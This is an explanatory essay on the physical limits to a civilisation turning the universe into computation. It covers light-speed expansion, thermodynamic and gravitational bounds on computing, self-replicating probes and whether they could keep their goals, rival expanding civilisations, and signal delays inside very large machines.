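The inequality holds because the frontier can't move outwards faster than light. The larger the sphere, the smaller the percentage that a light-speed frontier can add in a year. Growth at a steady rate $r$ must therefore stop when the radius reaches

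$$R = \frac{3c}{r}.$$

At 2 per cent a year, this is 150 light-years. At one doubling a year, roughly the pace of Kurzweil's computing curves, $r$ is 0.69 and the radius is about 4.3 light-years, the distance to Alpha Centauri. Matter is not spread uniformly on so small a scale, but a civilisation that doubled its matter every year would still be unable to keep up that rate long enough to finish using a second star system. For it to reach the edge of the affectable universe while still growing exponentially, each doubling would have to take billions of years.

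Growth continues once light speed limits it, but each doubling takes longer than the last. Doubling the volume of a sphere requires extending its radius by 26 per cent. At light speed, that takes 39 years from a radius of 150 light-years, 260 years from 1,000 light-years and 13,000 years from 50,000 light-years.

In 1975 the astrophysicist Sebastian von Hoerner applied this argument to the growth of the human population, then about 2 per cent a year, and found that settlement would reach its limit at about 50 parsecs (163 light-years) around the year 2500. Mullan and Haqq-Misra (2018), in *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications*, repeated the calculation with more recent growth rates of 0.87 to 1.23 per cent and found a limit of 70 to 100 parsecs, reached between 2900 and 3400. They add that if a technical obstacle holds the frontier below light speed, the radius shrinks in proportion.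 At a tenth of light speed, settlement growing at 2 per cent a year would reach its limit 15 light-years from Earth.

In 2002 Colin McInnes named this barrier the "light cage limit". According to *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014), he argued that a civilisation that hits the limit either collapses or agrees to keep its growth to a permanently sustainable level. The geometry doesn't require either outcome, because a civilisation could go on expanding at light speed for billions of years if its economy could function with a growth rate that fell every year.

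Better design can also increase computing without any new matter, but it delays the limit only briefly. If computing doubles every year, a design that gets a thousand times more computing out of every kilogram delays the limit by ten years, and physics restricts how many times such a gain can be repeated.

### The "Asimov limit"

Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, apply the same geometry to energy. They call the result the Asimov limit and cite Isaac Asimov's 1956 story "The Last Question". Their critical radius, which they write as $c/(r/3)$, is identical to $3c/r$. They then work out how long a civilisation would take to get there:

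$$t = \frac{1}{r}\ln\left(\frac{\text{power of all stars within } 3c/r}{\text{power used today}}\right).$$

Because of the logarithm, even enormous resources last only a modest multiple of $1/r$. Energy use that grew by 1 per cent a year would reach the limit in about 4,400 years, at a radius of 300 light-years. At 3 per cent, it would do so in about 1,300 years, at 100 light-years. Nachtrieb and Smith are most concerned with 15 per cent, the rate at which they say AI's demand for power has grown over the last five years. At that rate, humanity would be using the Sun's entire output in about 204 years and would reach the light-speed limit 33 years later.

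They describe this last stage as the transition to a civilisation that controls a whole galaxy, which is misleading. At 15 per cent a year, the critical radius is 20 light-years. A sphere of that radius contains about 130 stars, while the Milky Way is about 100,000 light-years across.

The dates are also much less certain than the distances. Nachtrieb and Smith start with all human energy use and assume it grows as fast as AI, which used 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024. Starting with AI's own consumption would add about 40 years. Nobody knows whether a rate observed for five years will last for two centuries. None of this affects the radius, which depends only on the growth rate at the time and not on the level from which growth began.

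### Three hundred years at light speed

The same geometry can directly test Kurzweil's 300-year forecast. If a frontier left the solar system today at light speed and converted every star on arrival, after 300 years it would enclose a sphere of 113 million cubic light-years. Mullan and Haqq-Misra put the density of stars near the Sun at about 0.14 per cubic parsec, or one star in every 250 cubic light-years. At that density, the sphere would hold about 450,000 stars.

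The Milky Way has about 250 billion stars, so three centuries of perfect expansion would reach roughly one in every 550,000 of them, and none in any other large galaxy. Kurzweil's curve shows capacity rising by a factor of 10^90 over the same period, but reaching more stars could increase it by a factor of less than a million. By the end, the stock of matter would be growing by 1 per cent a year, but it would have to double every year to keep up with the curve.

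Kurzweil's forecast depends on something getting around the speed of light. If nothing does, the forecast is too far off for any change to the growth rate or starting date to correct it.

### How much of "all matter" is left

In standard cosmology, the light-speed limit means that no civilisation starting from one place could convert all matter. The affectable universe holds less than a twentieth of the galaxies we can already see. Cosmologists generally expect similar galaxies to continue well beyond the ones in view, perhaps for ever, in which case the reachable share of the whole is vanishingly small. Ord warns that the edge of the affectable universe would disappear if dark energy behaved differently from the standard model.

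Many civilisations together could reach more matter than any one of them could alone. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, models self-spreading machines that arise at random in different galaxies and expand at a constant speed relative to their surroundings. If the machines could first appear 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang and spread at close to light speed, one galaxy in a billion producing them would be enough to fill half of the universe by now. At a tenth of light speed, one in a million would be enough. Kipping takes our existence in an unconverted galaxy as evidence that such machines are extremely rare, though he allows that we might live in one of the remaining gaps.

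Saturation by many separate origins is therefore compatible with the light-speed limit, but it would not be the spread of our own singularity. Nor would it produce a single computer, because regions far enough apart could never exchange a signal. Even one civilisation would face this problem. According to *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022), if a civilisation expands at more than 26 per cent of light speed, most of its final volume could never signal home.

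The 20 billion galaxies that Ord counts as reachable contain between 10^21 and 10^23 stars. A civilisation expanding at light speed would reach half of those galaxies within 30 billion years and 99 per cent within 100 billion, while many stars were still burning. But most of the matter within reach may be useless to it. Ord points out that dark matter and the thin plasma between galaxies make up 98 per cent of all matter, and that nobody knows how to use either. If nobody ever learns, the share of reachable matter that a spreading intelligence cannot use will be larger than the share of visible matter that the horizon puts out of reach.

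## The case that energy, heat and gravity bind first

Light speed limits how much matter a civilisation can reach, but how much that matter can compute depends on other physics. On the rival view, a spreading machine reaches limits set by energy, heat and gravity long before it gets near a horizon. Energy limits how fast the machine can run and, together with its size, how much it can store. Heat limits how much information it can erase, and gravity limits how much of it can be in one place.

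### Energy, speed and memory

A bit has flipped only when a measurement could tell its new state from the old one with certainty. In quantum mechanics such a change takes time, and the less energy a system has, the longer it takes. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* (1998), proved that the shortest possible time is

$$t = \frac{h}{4E},$$

where $h$ is Planck's constant. This is the speed limit that Lloyd applied to the whole universe, with $E$ measured in the same way. One joule pays for at most 6 × 10^33 changes per second. That is the rate for flipping back and forth between two states, and a system that runs through a long series of different states manages only half of it.

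The limit on memory is the Bekenstein bound, which Tipler used in his proof. A sphere of radius $R$ that contains energy $E$ can hold at most

$$I = \frac{2\pi R E}{\hbar c \ln 2}$$

bits. Bekenstein found it by thinking about black holes, yet the gravitational constant does not appear in it. *Flat space physics from holography* concludes that gravity can't be what upholds the bound, and according to *Jerusalem Lectures on Black Holes and Quantum Information* (2014), a precise version holds in any relativistic quantum field theory. Gravity sets a separate ceiling, the holographic bound, of about 10^69 bits for each square metre of a region's surface. *Entropy applications in cosmology* (2026) gives the reason: packing in any more would turn the region into a black hole.

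Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), calculated the physical limits of a one-kilogram, one-litre computer. If it could use all its mass as energy, it would perform 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second on about 2 × 10^31 bits. The Bekenstein bound is much looser at this size, permitting roughly 10^11 times more memory. The computer would be a ball of radiation at 590 million degrees, and Lloyd compares the state of its memory to a thermonuclear explosion. A kilogram of ordinary atoms, with one bit on each nucleus, could perform about 10^40 operations per second.

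Kurzweil's ceiling of 10^50 calculations per second for a kilogram is close to Lloyd's higher figure. Using ordinary atoms lowers the ceiling by a factor of ten billion. But if computing power grew a thousandfold per decade, it would reach the lower ceiling only 33 years sooner, so the energy limit alone does little to weaken the saturation view.

### Getting rid of heat

Computers also have to erase information, and erasing produces heat. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed in 1961 that clearing one bit releases at least

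$$E = kT\ln 2,$$

where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant and $T$ is the temperature of whatever absorbs the heat. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, this is 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. The reason is that the basic laws of motion never turn two different states into the same one. Resetting a memory cell to 0 removes the difference between its two possible contents, so that difference has to go somewhere else, usually into the random motion of molecules.

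Today's machines are far from this limit. Gurses (2026), in *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales*, puts the energy of one switch of a current logic gate at 0.65 × 10^−15 joules, about 230,000 times Landauer's minimum at room temperature. Humanity's entire energy supply could power 1.3 × 10^28 such switches per second.

In 1973 Charles Bennett, also of IBM, found that a computer doesn't have to erase anything while it calculates. It can keep every intermediate result, copy out the answer and then run the whole program backwards, which returns its memory to the starting state. *Back to the Future* (2018), which argues for this kind of reversible computing, says that Bennett's hope of using it to make all computing more efficient languished for years. Gurses notes that the savings from reversible logic come with extra area and delay. It also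 can't avoid every erasure, because a computer still needs blank memory for its answers and has to correct its errors.

Lloyd calculates that his one-kilogram computer could radiate away its faulty bits through its surface only if fewer than one operation in ten billion went wrong. Even then, it would have to take in and give off 4 × 10^26 watts, about the output of the Sun.

Size makes cooling harder, because heat arises throughout a machine's volume and leaves only through its surface. Suppose that each cubic metre of a ball of radius $R$ produces $q$ watts, and that the surface radiates at temperature $T$. To avoid overheating, the ball needs

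$$\tfrac{4}{3}\pi R^3 q \le 4\pi R^2 \sigma T^4, \quad\text{so}\quad q \le \frac{3\sigma T^4}{R},$$

where $\sigma$ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant. Doubling the radius halves the heat that each cubic metre may produce. A ball with the size and mass of the Earth could shed 2.3 × 10^17 watts at 300 kelvin, which is only 40 billionths of a watt per kilogram. At Landauer's limit, each kilogram could erase 1.4 × 10^13 bits per second. If the same kilogram performed the 10^40 operations that Lloyd allows ordinary matter, only about one in 10^27 of them could erase anything.

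The obvious way to deal with the heat is to spread the machine out. Gurses calculates how large a radiator a civilisation would need at different levels of the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by the power they use. A Type II civilisation uses 10^26 watts, about a quarter of the Sun's output. At 300 kelvin its radiator would have a radius of 130 million kilometres, slightly less than the Earth's distance from the Sun. At 3 kelvin, erasing a bit would take a hundredth of the energy, so the machine could compute more with the same power. But the radius would grow to 2.3 trillion kilometres, partly because the radiator would be barely warmer than the sky. Light would take about 15 minutes to cross the first radiator and about six months to cross the second, so the parts of the colder machine would be less able to work as one.

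### Gravity and the largest solid machine

A ball of ordinary matter can't grow for ever. A mass $M$ becomes a black hole if it fits within a radius of $2GM/c^2$, where $G$ is the gravitational constant. At a fixed density $\rho$, the mass grows as the cube of the ball's radius, so this critical radius grows faster than the ball does and eventually catches up with it. Setting the two equal gives

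$$R = \sqrt{\frac{3c^2}{8\pi G\rho}}.$$

A ball of matter with the density of water would be a black hole if its radius reached 400 million kilometres, or 2.7 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. It would have the mass of 136 million Suns, and light travels a distance equal to its diameter in about 45 minutes.

No solid machine would get anywhere near the size at which it would become a black hole, because its own gravity would crush it first. The pressure at the centre of a uniform ball is $\tfrac{2}{3}\pi G\rho^2R^2$. For water, this reaches 2 billion pascals at a radius of 4,000 kilometres, less than the Earth's, and that pressure compresses water severely. At the black-hole size, the same formula gives a pressure ten billion times higher. Heat holds stars up, but those above about 25 times the Sun's mass still end as black holes, according to *That is not dead which can eternal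 lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017).

A bigger machine has to be a loose swarm of orbiting parts, and the larger the swarm, the thinner it must be. With a radius of one light-year, its average density could not exceed 1.8 milligrams per cubic metre, hundreds of thousands of times thinner than air. Because gravity sets a minimum size for any mass, and light takes time to cross it, the black-hole formula also gives a shortest crossing time, $4GM/c^3$, or about 20 microseconds for each Sun's worth of matter. Light would take at least seven and a half months to cross a galaxy of a trillion Suns, dark matter included, even if it were packed almost densely enough to collapse into a black hole.

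### Waiting for a colder universe

If erasing a bit takes less energy in colder surroundings, a civilisation in a cooling universe might do best to save its energy for later. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković call this the aestivation hypothesis, after animals that sleep through the hot season, and propose it as a reason we see no aliens. The radiation left over from the Big Bang, now at 2.7 kelvin, cools as space expands. In about 1.4 trillion years it will be colder than the radiation from the cosmic event horizon, which is at 2.7 × 10^−30 kelvin, and the temperature of the sky will stop falling. A joule could then erase about 10^30 times as many bits as it can now.

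On that figure, how far a civilisation spread would hardly affect how much computing it could do. The mass of the Earth, converted to energy and spent in the far future, would power more computing than burning the whole observable universe today.

The practical gain would be much smaller. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that below about 10^−8 kelvin, memory errors come mainly from quantum tunnelling, which further cooling does not prevent. They describe a more realistic machine working at that temperature, with a gain of about 270 million times over running at the sky's present temperature. To stay so cold, it would have to run extremely slowly. Even with the size and mass of a supercluster of galaxies, 326 million light-years across, it would use only 10^10 watts, about the output of a large power station. Spending energy 10,000 times more slowly yields only ten times as many erasures.

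Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reject the reason for waiting. They argue that erasing memory uses up negentropy, a measure of how far a system is from complete disorder, and that one bit of negentropy erases one bit of memory at any temperature. Waiting helps only if the unwanted disorder has to go into the background radiation, which is not the case today.

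An engine running between two bodies at different temperatures, such as a hot star and a cold cloud, can power the erasing and put the disorder into the colder body until the two reach the same temperature. The number of erasures doesn't depend on the temperature of the sky, so it is the same now as in a trillion years. When the bodies are exhausted, the civilisation can box up some background radiation, which is at a different temperature from the spent matter, and immediately run an engine between the box and the matter. The disorder then goes into the box instead of the open sky. Waiting allows more erasures only once the civilisation controls all the matter it can ever get and has run all of it down to a single temperature.

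The reply by Bennett and colleagues is persuasive on the physics. Sandberg and colleagues had noted that ordered systems other than energy stores could be used to erase information, but they assumed that making such systems would take work. Bennett and colleagues point out that the present universe is full of them. They do not rule out a long sleep at the very end, and they warn that their model ignores much of what happens to radiation in an expanding universe. They also add that even reversible machines suffer something like friction, which grows with the speed of each step and which the original argument left out.

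Their correction makes distance matter to capacity again. If a civilisation should gather all accessible matter before it sleeps, how much it can compute depends on how far it can reach. Bennett and colleagues say the cooling sky gives it an extra reason to take as much of the universe as possible, including inert matter that would otherwise be useless.

### How far these limits are causal

Several of the formulas contain $c$, but that does not make them limits on what can influence what. Landauer's does not contain $c$. The Margolus–Levitin limit includes it only when $E = mc^2$ converts a mass into energy, where $c^2$ is just a conversion factor. In the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, $c$ helps determine how much radiation a hot surface emits. Lloyd shows that dividing the same energy among more logic gates leaves the total number of operations per second unchanged, so the Margolus–Levitin limit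 would be the same if a machine were split into sealed parts that never exchange a signal.

The black-hole limit is different because a black hole's edge is a causal boundary. A computer that collapses into a black hole becomes useless to everyone outside mainly because its answers can't get out. Lloyd considers the possibility that the answers escape in scrambled form as the hole evaporates. A one-kilogram black hole would last about 10^−19 seconds and perform at most 10^32 operations in that time.

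Causality may also be necessary for any firm limit on computing speed. Lloyd's calculation assumes that every operation takes the machine to a clearly distinguishable state. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, describes quantum computers that break this assumption. Part of each machine acts as a clock that records which step comes next, and a broad wave spreads this record over many steps at once. As the wave moves along the clock, the machine can carry out any number of operations while passing through only about three distinguishable states. The number of operations per second can therefore be arbitrarily large relative to the machine's energy.

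Jordan doubts that this makes computing speed unlimited. Speed is still limited if bits can only be packed so densely and signals can only travel so fast, because a signal must cross the gap between two neighbouring bits before they can interact. Whether such a machine could survive noise is an open question. But energy alone does not set the general limit that Lloyd derived from it, and the review *Quantum speed limits* (2017) accepts this.

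The table shows which limit binds at each scale. The last three rows give capacity in erasures at Landauer's minimum energy, so a reversible computer could perform more operations than these rows show.

| Machine | Reach | Unity | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One kilogram in one litre | None: the matter is already in hand | Light delay, under a nanosecond | Heat: errors must leave through the surface |
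| Ball with the Earth's size and mass | Energy to dig up and rework the planet | Light delay, 0.04 seconds | Heat: 8 × 10^37 erasures per second at 300 K |
| Swarm using 10^26 watts | Energy and building time: decades, against hours for light | Light delay, with heat setting the size: 15 minutes at 300 K, 6 months at 3 K | Power and heat: 3.5 × 10^46 erasures per second at 300 K |
| Galaxy using 10^36 watts | Light speed: 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way | Light delay, with heat setting the size: 3 years at 300 K, 51,000 years at 3 K | Power and heat: 3.5 × 10^58 erasures per second at 3 K |

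Energy is a tighter limit on reach than light speed only within a single planetary system. Armstrong and Sandberg's collectors would take 31 years to use up Mercury, which light from the Sun reaches in minutes. Between stars, light speed is the tighter limit, because the Sun could supply the energy to launch the probes in hours, while the flights would take years or far longer. For unity, light delay is the tightest limit in every row, although heat and gravity determine how long the delay is. The case for energy, heat and gravity is strongest on capacity, where heat limits a kilogram of matter as well as a galaxy.

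Beyond a single galaxy, the cosmic horizon also begins to limit computing capacity. Gurses calculates that a civilisation confined within its horizon could perform at most about 5 × 10^122 irreversible operations in its entire future, because the horizon can absorb only a finite amount of disorder.

Riedinger (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Quantum Search*, applies the same kind of limit to a single task, finding a secret key by trying every possibility. Unlike Jordan's general case, this task does have a minimum energy. To find an $n$-bit key with probability $P$ in time $t$, a quantum computer needs

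$$W \ge \frac{\hbar}{t}\sqrt{2^n P - 1}.$$

A 65-megawatt data centre running for five years would have at most a 1 per cent chance of finding a 394-bit key. Riedinger then supposes that someone converts all the matter within the event horizon into energy, 4.6 × 10^69 joules, and searches until stars stop forming in 100 trillion years. This search could be certain of finding a key of up to 830 bits. That key is only about twice as long, despite about 10^53 times the energy and far more time, because each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys.

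In this example the horizon determines how much energy is available, so causality limits capacity by limiting how much matter the machine can reach. Riedinger deliberately ignores the time needed to gather the matter and the delays inside the machine. Gravity would make those internal delays very long, because that much mass would collapse into a black hole unless it filled a region about 8 billion light-years in radius, which a signal would take 16 billion years to cross.

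## The case that intelligence can spread without being one machine

A probe that carries its own plans, tools and reasoning can turn a galaxy into computing matter whether or not its home still exists. On this view, causality rules out a single universe-wide machine but does not stop intelligence from spreading.

The dispute is over whether the colonies would keep their original goals once nobody could correct them. If they did, colonies across billions of galaxies could follow one plan without ever communicating. If their goals drifted, they would become strangers or rivals, and the fastest to spread would take the most territory.

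### Copying without contact

Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026), in *The Search for Technosignatures*, point out that a single civilisation could spread self-copying probes across most of the galaxy. At a tenth of light speed, it could have crossed the Milky Way 4,500 times since the Earth formed.

Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, describes expansion as a distributed process run by machines that do their computing locally. The probes would not have to copy themselves perfectly, because they could repair themselves, scavenge parts and send out only a few successors each. Ivliev also assumes that the launching civilisation could still shut down any of its outposts. That is plausible within 100 light-years, where an order takes at most a century to arrive. But the launching civilisation would never learn that a colony beyond Ord's halfway limit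 needed shutting down, so whatever keeps such a colony to its purpose has to travel with it.

### Goals that survive 1,650 copyings

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-In* that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all the mental work people do, would make it possible to preserve detailed goals for millions and perhaps trillions of years. They claim only that this is feasible, not that anyone will do it. A stored AI mind could answer questions about situations its makers never foresaw, whereas written instructions leave gaps that later readers fill in their own way. A colony could carry the whole mind with it.

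How reliable would the copying have to be? At the galaxy density Ord uses, neighbouring galaxies are on average about 10 million light-years apart. Probes that hop this far each time would need about 1,650 generations to approach the edge of the affectable universe, 16.5 billion light-years away. If each hop carries an independent chance $p$ of an uncorrected change in the goals, the chance that they survive along one line of descent is

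$$(1-p)^{1650} \approx e^{-1650p}.$$

If each hop had a 1 per cent chance of changing a line's goals, only one line in 16 million would still have its original goals after about 1,650 hops. If the chance were 1 in 1,650, about 37 per cent of lines would. For 99 per cent to do so, the chance would have to be about 1 in 165,000 per hop.

Keeping every colony faithful is much harder than keeping a typical one faithful. Settling 20 billion galaxies takes at least 20 billion copyings, so even if each copying had only a 1 in 165,000 chance of introducing a change, new changes would arise in about 120,000 galaxies, and each could pass its change on. The expected number of changes falls below one only if the chance per copying is below 1 in 20 billion.

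Digital storage can meet that standard. Suppose that a probe holds every bit of its goals five times over and resets all five to the majority value once a day. An error then lasts only if at least three of the five flip on the same day. If each has a daily chance of 1.5 × 10^−11 of flipping, a plausible rate for ordinary computer memory, the chance of this is

$$10 \times (1.5\times10^{-11})^3 \approx 3.4\times10^{-32}$$

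per stored bit per day. For a petabyte of goals on a flight of 10 million years, the chance of even one lasting error is about one in a million. With three copies of each bit there would be about 20,000 errors, and with seven the chance of any error falls to about 5 × 10^−17. Later flights would take longer, because the gaps between galaxies grow, but the risk rises only in proportion to the time.

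This calculation assumes that errors occur independently in each copy and that something supplies power and replaces worn-out memory throughout the flight. It covers only the file that records the goals. A mind that learns may come to apply the same goals differently, and Finnveden and colleagues say it isn't clear whether an AI's goals can be kept separate from the rest of its thinking. One remedy is to ask many copies the same question and use a stored original to restore any that have drifted. A very cautious colony could also keep its AI away from questions that might change it.

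Comparing copies catches a fault only if some of the copies don't share it. If a clever but false argument exploits a weakness they all share, they will all accept it, so a vote won't reveal the error. This seems a more serious threat to the goals than flipped bits, and nobody can calculate how likely it is at each hop.

Hardware can decay too. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, notes that imprecise machines build still less precise ones, even if their software does not change. In his toy model, each generation loses 5 per cent of its function, and copying fails once function drops below 10 per cent of the original. The probes die out after 45 generations, having spread 225 light-years. To last 1,650 generations, they would have to lose less than 0.14 per cent each time.

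Kowald accepts that a sufficiently accurate probe would avoid this fate, as living cells do, because above a threshold of accuracy the error rate settles at a stable level instead of rising with every generation. He argues that nobody would build probes that accurate, because builders with finite lives want quick results from nearby stars. That may be true of biological explorers, but it is a weak reason to expect long-lived machines whose purpose is to spread to fail.

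*Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) suggests combining error-correcting codes with a cap on the number of generations, like the limit on how many times human cells can divide. The cap would stop mutant probes from spreading indefinitely, but it would stop accurate copies too. With a cap of 50 generations and hops of 10 million light-years, expansion would end 500 million light-years from home.

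### What selection would favour

The expansion need not slow if the probes' goals drift. *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* (2022) suggests that mutated probes could evolve into many species, including some that prey on other probes, while the expansion continued. Carl Sagan and William Newman warned in 1983 that mutants might turn all the matter in the galaxy into more probes. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) recounts that Tipler conceded the danger but replied that engineers, unlike evolution, can build in restrictions from the start.

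In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson gives the most detailed account of where selection would lead. He assumes that colonists' values vary or can change, that colonies act independently, and that whoever reaches an empty star system first keeps it. The light-speed limit helps justify the last assumption, since no authority could easily protect empty systems from ships that travel almost as fast as the news of their approach.

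Suppose that a colony launches $N$ probes and that one in $A$ survives to found another colony. The number of successors is then

$$G = \frac{N}{A}.$$

If a colony at the frontier launches 1,000 probes and one in 100 survives, it has ten successors. Some colonists could launch earlier, with fewer probes, and still leave more than one successor. Their descendants would pull ahead and become the new frontier, where colonists could do the same again. The process stops only when $G$ has fallen to 1, at which point each colony leaves one successor on average and has no spare growth left to trade for speed.

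Hanson's model would count against the saturation view even if the wave of colonization never stopped. In the model, colonists only ever occupy up to a certain share of star systems. Few colonists stay far behind the frontier, and those who do hurry to catch up. Most of the matter in large regions could therefore remain unused after the wave had passed.

Hanson's result needs inherited differences between colonies, which error correction is meant to remove. Hanson (2008) says that the mix of colonists will depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. Fixing every colony's goals before the first launch would be very strong coordination. But it would have to work almost everywhere, because a single colony that mutated to spread faster could found a new frontier.

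*Space races* also points out that Hanson's colonists make short hops, so selection acts over many generations, whereas a plan for long-range settlement has few. If probes launch from home directly to every galaxy, as Armstrong and Sandberg propose, each galaxy is only one intergalactic copying away from the original. Selection for speed also has less variation to act on near light speed, since a mutant can't travel more than about 1 per cent faster than a probe already moving at 99 per cent of $c$. A colony with other goals can send out its probes first, then spend the rest of its resources on computing. Hanson's outcome is most likely for slow probes that copy themselves many times, and much less likely for a fast launch from a single place.

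### Territory that others may already hold

Perfectly preserved goals would not help a colony take galaxies that another civilisation already occupied. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) estimates how common such civilisations might be. It calls them "grabby", meaning that they expand quickly, last a long time, visibly change the regions they hold and prevent newcomers like us from arising there.

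Hanson and colleagues start from how early we seem to have appeared. If life has to pass $n$ very unlikely steps to reach our level, the chance that it does so within a time $T$ grows as $T^n$. With six such steps, doubling the time available multiplies the chance by 64. Many stars will far outlast the Sun, so nearly all advanced life should appear long after today. Hanson and colleagues propose that grabby civilisations will have taken the empty space by then, so civilisations like ours can arise only early, while there is still empty space to arise in.

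From this they estimate that grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe's volume and that we could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. Each would eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Even the higher figure is about 0.15 per cent of the 20 billion galaxies that Ord counts as reachable. If these estimates are right, other civilisations would stop ours long before the cosmic horizon did.

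The estimate depends heavily on the model of unlikely steps, which, as Kipping notes, other researchers have forcefully challenged. It also relies heavily on a single case, because it treats our own date as a typical starting date for a grabby civilisation. Kipping reaches a similar share without the unlikely steps, but he makes the disputed assumption that we are more likely to live in a universe with more observers. More frequent origins produce more observers, until spreading machines take over the places where new observers would have arisen. The two effects balance when machines have filled about 63 per cent of the universe. He presents this figure only as a rough guide.

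A civilisation that waits to expand until it sees a rival may lose most of the space it could have taken. Olson (2017), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, considers a civilisation that sees another just starting to expand and immediately begins to expand at the same speed. If the other started 3 billion light-years away and both expand at half of light speed, Olson's formula gives the observers about 35 per cent of the volume they could otherwise have taken. At 90 per cent of light speed they keep 6 per cent, and at 99 per cent they keep less than 1 per cent. A rival moving at nearly light speed follows close behind the light from its start, so it has almost reached the observers by the time they see it.

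### Acting alike without signals

Copies of the same mind may be able to coordinate without exchanging signals. Imagine two colonies that can each burn fuel in a race for the cluster of galaxies between them. If neither races, they share the cluster and gain 3 units each. If both race, they still share it, but the wasted fuel cuts their gains to 1 each. If only one races, it gains 4 and the other gets nothing. Each colony gains more by racing, whatever the other does.

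But if both colonies run the same program and face the same situation, they will make the same choice. The only possible results are 3 units each or 1 unit each, so each colony should hold back. Douglas Hofstadter called this kind of reasoning "superrationality" in 1983. It doesn't require anything to travel faster than light, because the colonies act alike as a result of a shared past in which both came from the same original.

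Many decision theorists reject the argument. Under causal decision theory, an agent should consider only the effects of its choice. Neither colony can affect the other, so each should race. The launching civilisation can avoid this dispute by building a rule against racing into the copies before they separate. The rule then works whichever theory is correct, as long as it survives the copying.

Neither method lets one copy learn what another has just seen. A shared policy specifies what each colony should do for every observation it might make, so one copy can work out how the other would respond to any event, but not which event has happened. If one colony tosses a coin and the other has to match the result, the second will be right half the time, however intelligent both are.

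Mathematics is different, because any copy with enough computing power can prove the same theorem for itself. Colonies could divide a huge search between them before they parted. But if one found the answer, the others would never know, and each would have to repeat the whole search to get it.

### One computer or many?

Whether isolated computers running the same program amount to one universe-wide computer depends partly on what "computer" means. One reason to count them as one is that a single design and set of goals would explain what happened in every galaxy. Any colony given the same question and the same local facts would give the same answer. Contact would not help with some goals, such as running as many minds as possible, because a billion isolated galaxies can run as many as a billion connected ones.

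The main reason to deny that disconnected machines form a single computer is that the parts of a computer affect one another. A warehouse full of identical laptops with no network is not a supercomputer, even if it has as much total memory. If the laptops all run the same program on the same data, they produce the same result. If they work on different data, nobody can combine their results. Adding more laptops doesn't help solve a problem that needs more memory than any one of them has.

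By that standard, isolated colonies are many computers, however much matter they convert. If the conscious universe that Kurzweil expects needs parts that can respond to one another, the colonies fall short of that too, because sharing a program doesn't let them respond to one another.

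## Whether a machine light-years across could think as one

Colonies that can never exchange signals are separate computers. But inside a galaxy, or a group of galaxies held together by gravity, every signal eventually arrives, so the parts of a very large machine could keep affecting one another. Whether they could think as one depends on how long each part has to wait for signals from the others.

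### How long the wait would feel

Subjective delay is a signal's travel time measured in the waiting machine's thinking time. Futurists often imagine minds that think a million times faster than humans, because electronic circuits switch at least a million times faster than nerve cells fire. To such a mind, light would seem to travel at 300 metres per second, slightly slower than sound in air. The table shows how long such a mind would wait for a reply.

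| Round trip to | Time by the clock | Time for a mind a million times faster |
|---|---|---|
| The far side of the Earth | 0.13 seconds | 1.5 days |
| The Moon | 2.6 seconds | 30 days |
| The far side of the Earth's orbit | 33 minutes | 63 years |
| A star 10 light-years away | 20 years | 20 million years |
| The far side of the Milky Way | 200,000 years | 200 billion years |

Two minds could still cooperate if each reply took about a month to arrive, as people in London and New York did by letter in the age of steamships. But they could not share a train of thought with that delay, and across the Earth's orbit a single question and answer would take most of a human lifetime.

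Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, uses a more general measure, which compares the time a signal takes to cross a system with the time of one basic step inside it:

$$\text{delay ratio} = \frac{\text{length}}{\text{signal speed} \times \text{step time}}.$$

Nerve signals travel at about 100 metres per second, so they cross the 10 centimetres of a human brain in about a millisecond. A nerve cell's cycle lasts about as long, so the brain's ratio is about 1. Sandberg also sketches some giant computers. "Zeus", a diamond ball somewhat larger than the Earth, has a ratio of 4 × 10^10. "Uranos", a swarm orbiting the Sun at the Earth's distance, has a ratio of 6.7 × 10^14. The least unified is "Chronos", a ball of quark matter only about 100 kilometres in size, which would have to spin extremely fast to avoid becoming a black hole. Its parts react so quickly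 that its ratio is 3 × 10^20.

A machine can keep its ratio near 1 only by staying small or running slowly. If its radius is $R$ and its signals travel at light speed, each step must last at least $2R/c$, so a machine one light-year across could take at most one step a year. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* applies this limit to a planet-sized machine and gets about 25 steps per second. At 10 billion steps per second, not far above the speed of today's chips, light covers 3 centimetres per step. Sandberg estimates that a mind running at human speed could be about 30,000 kilometres across before delays began to slow it down.

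### What size is good for

The delay ratio also determines what kind of work suits a machine. Lloyd calculates it for his one-kilogram, one-litre computer, in which each bit can flip about 10^19 times per second, or roughly ten billion times while a signal crosses the computer's 10 centimetres. Almost all of its work therefore has to be parallel, with many parts calculating at once and seldom exchanging signals.

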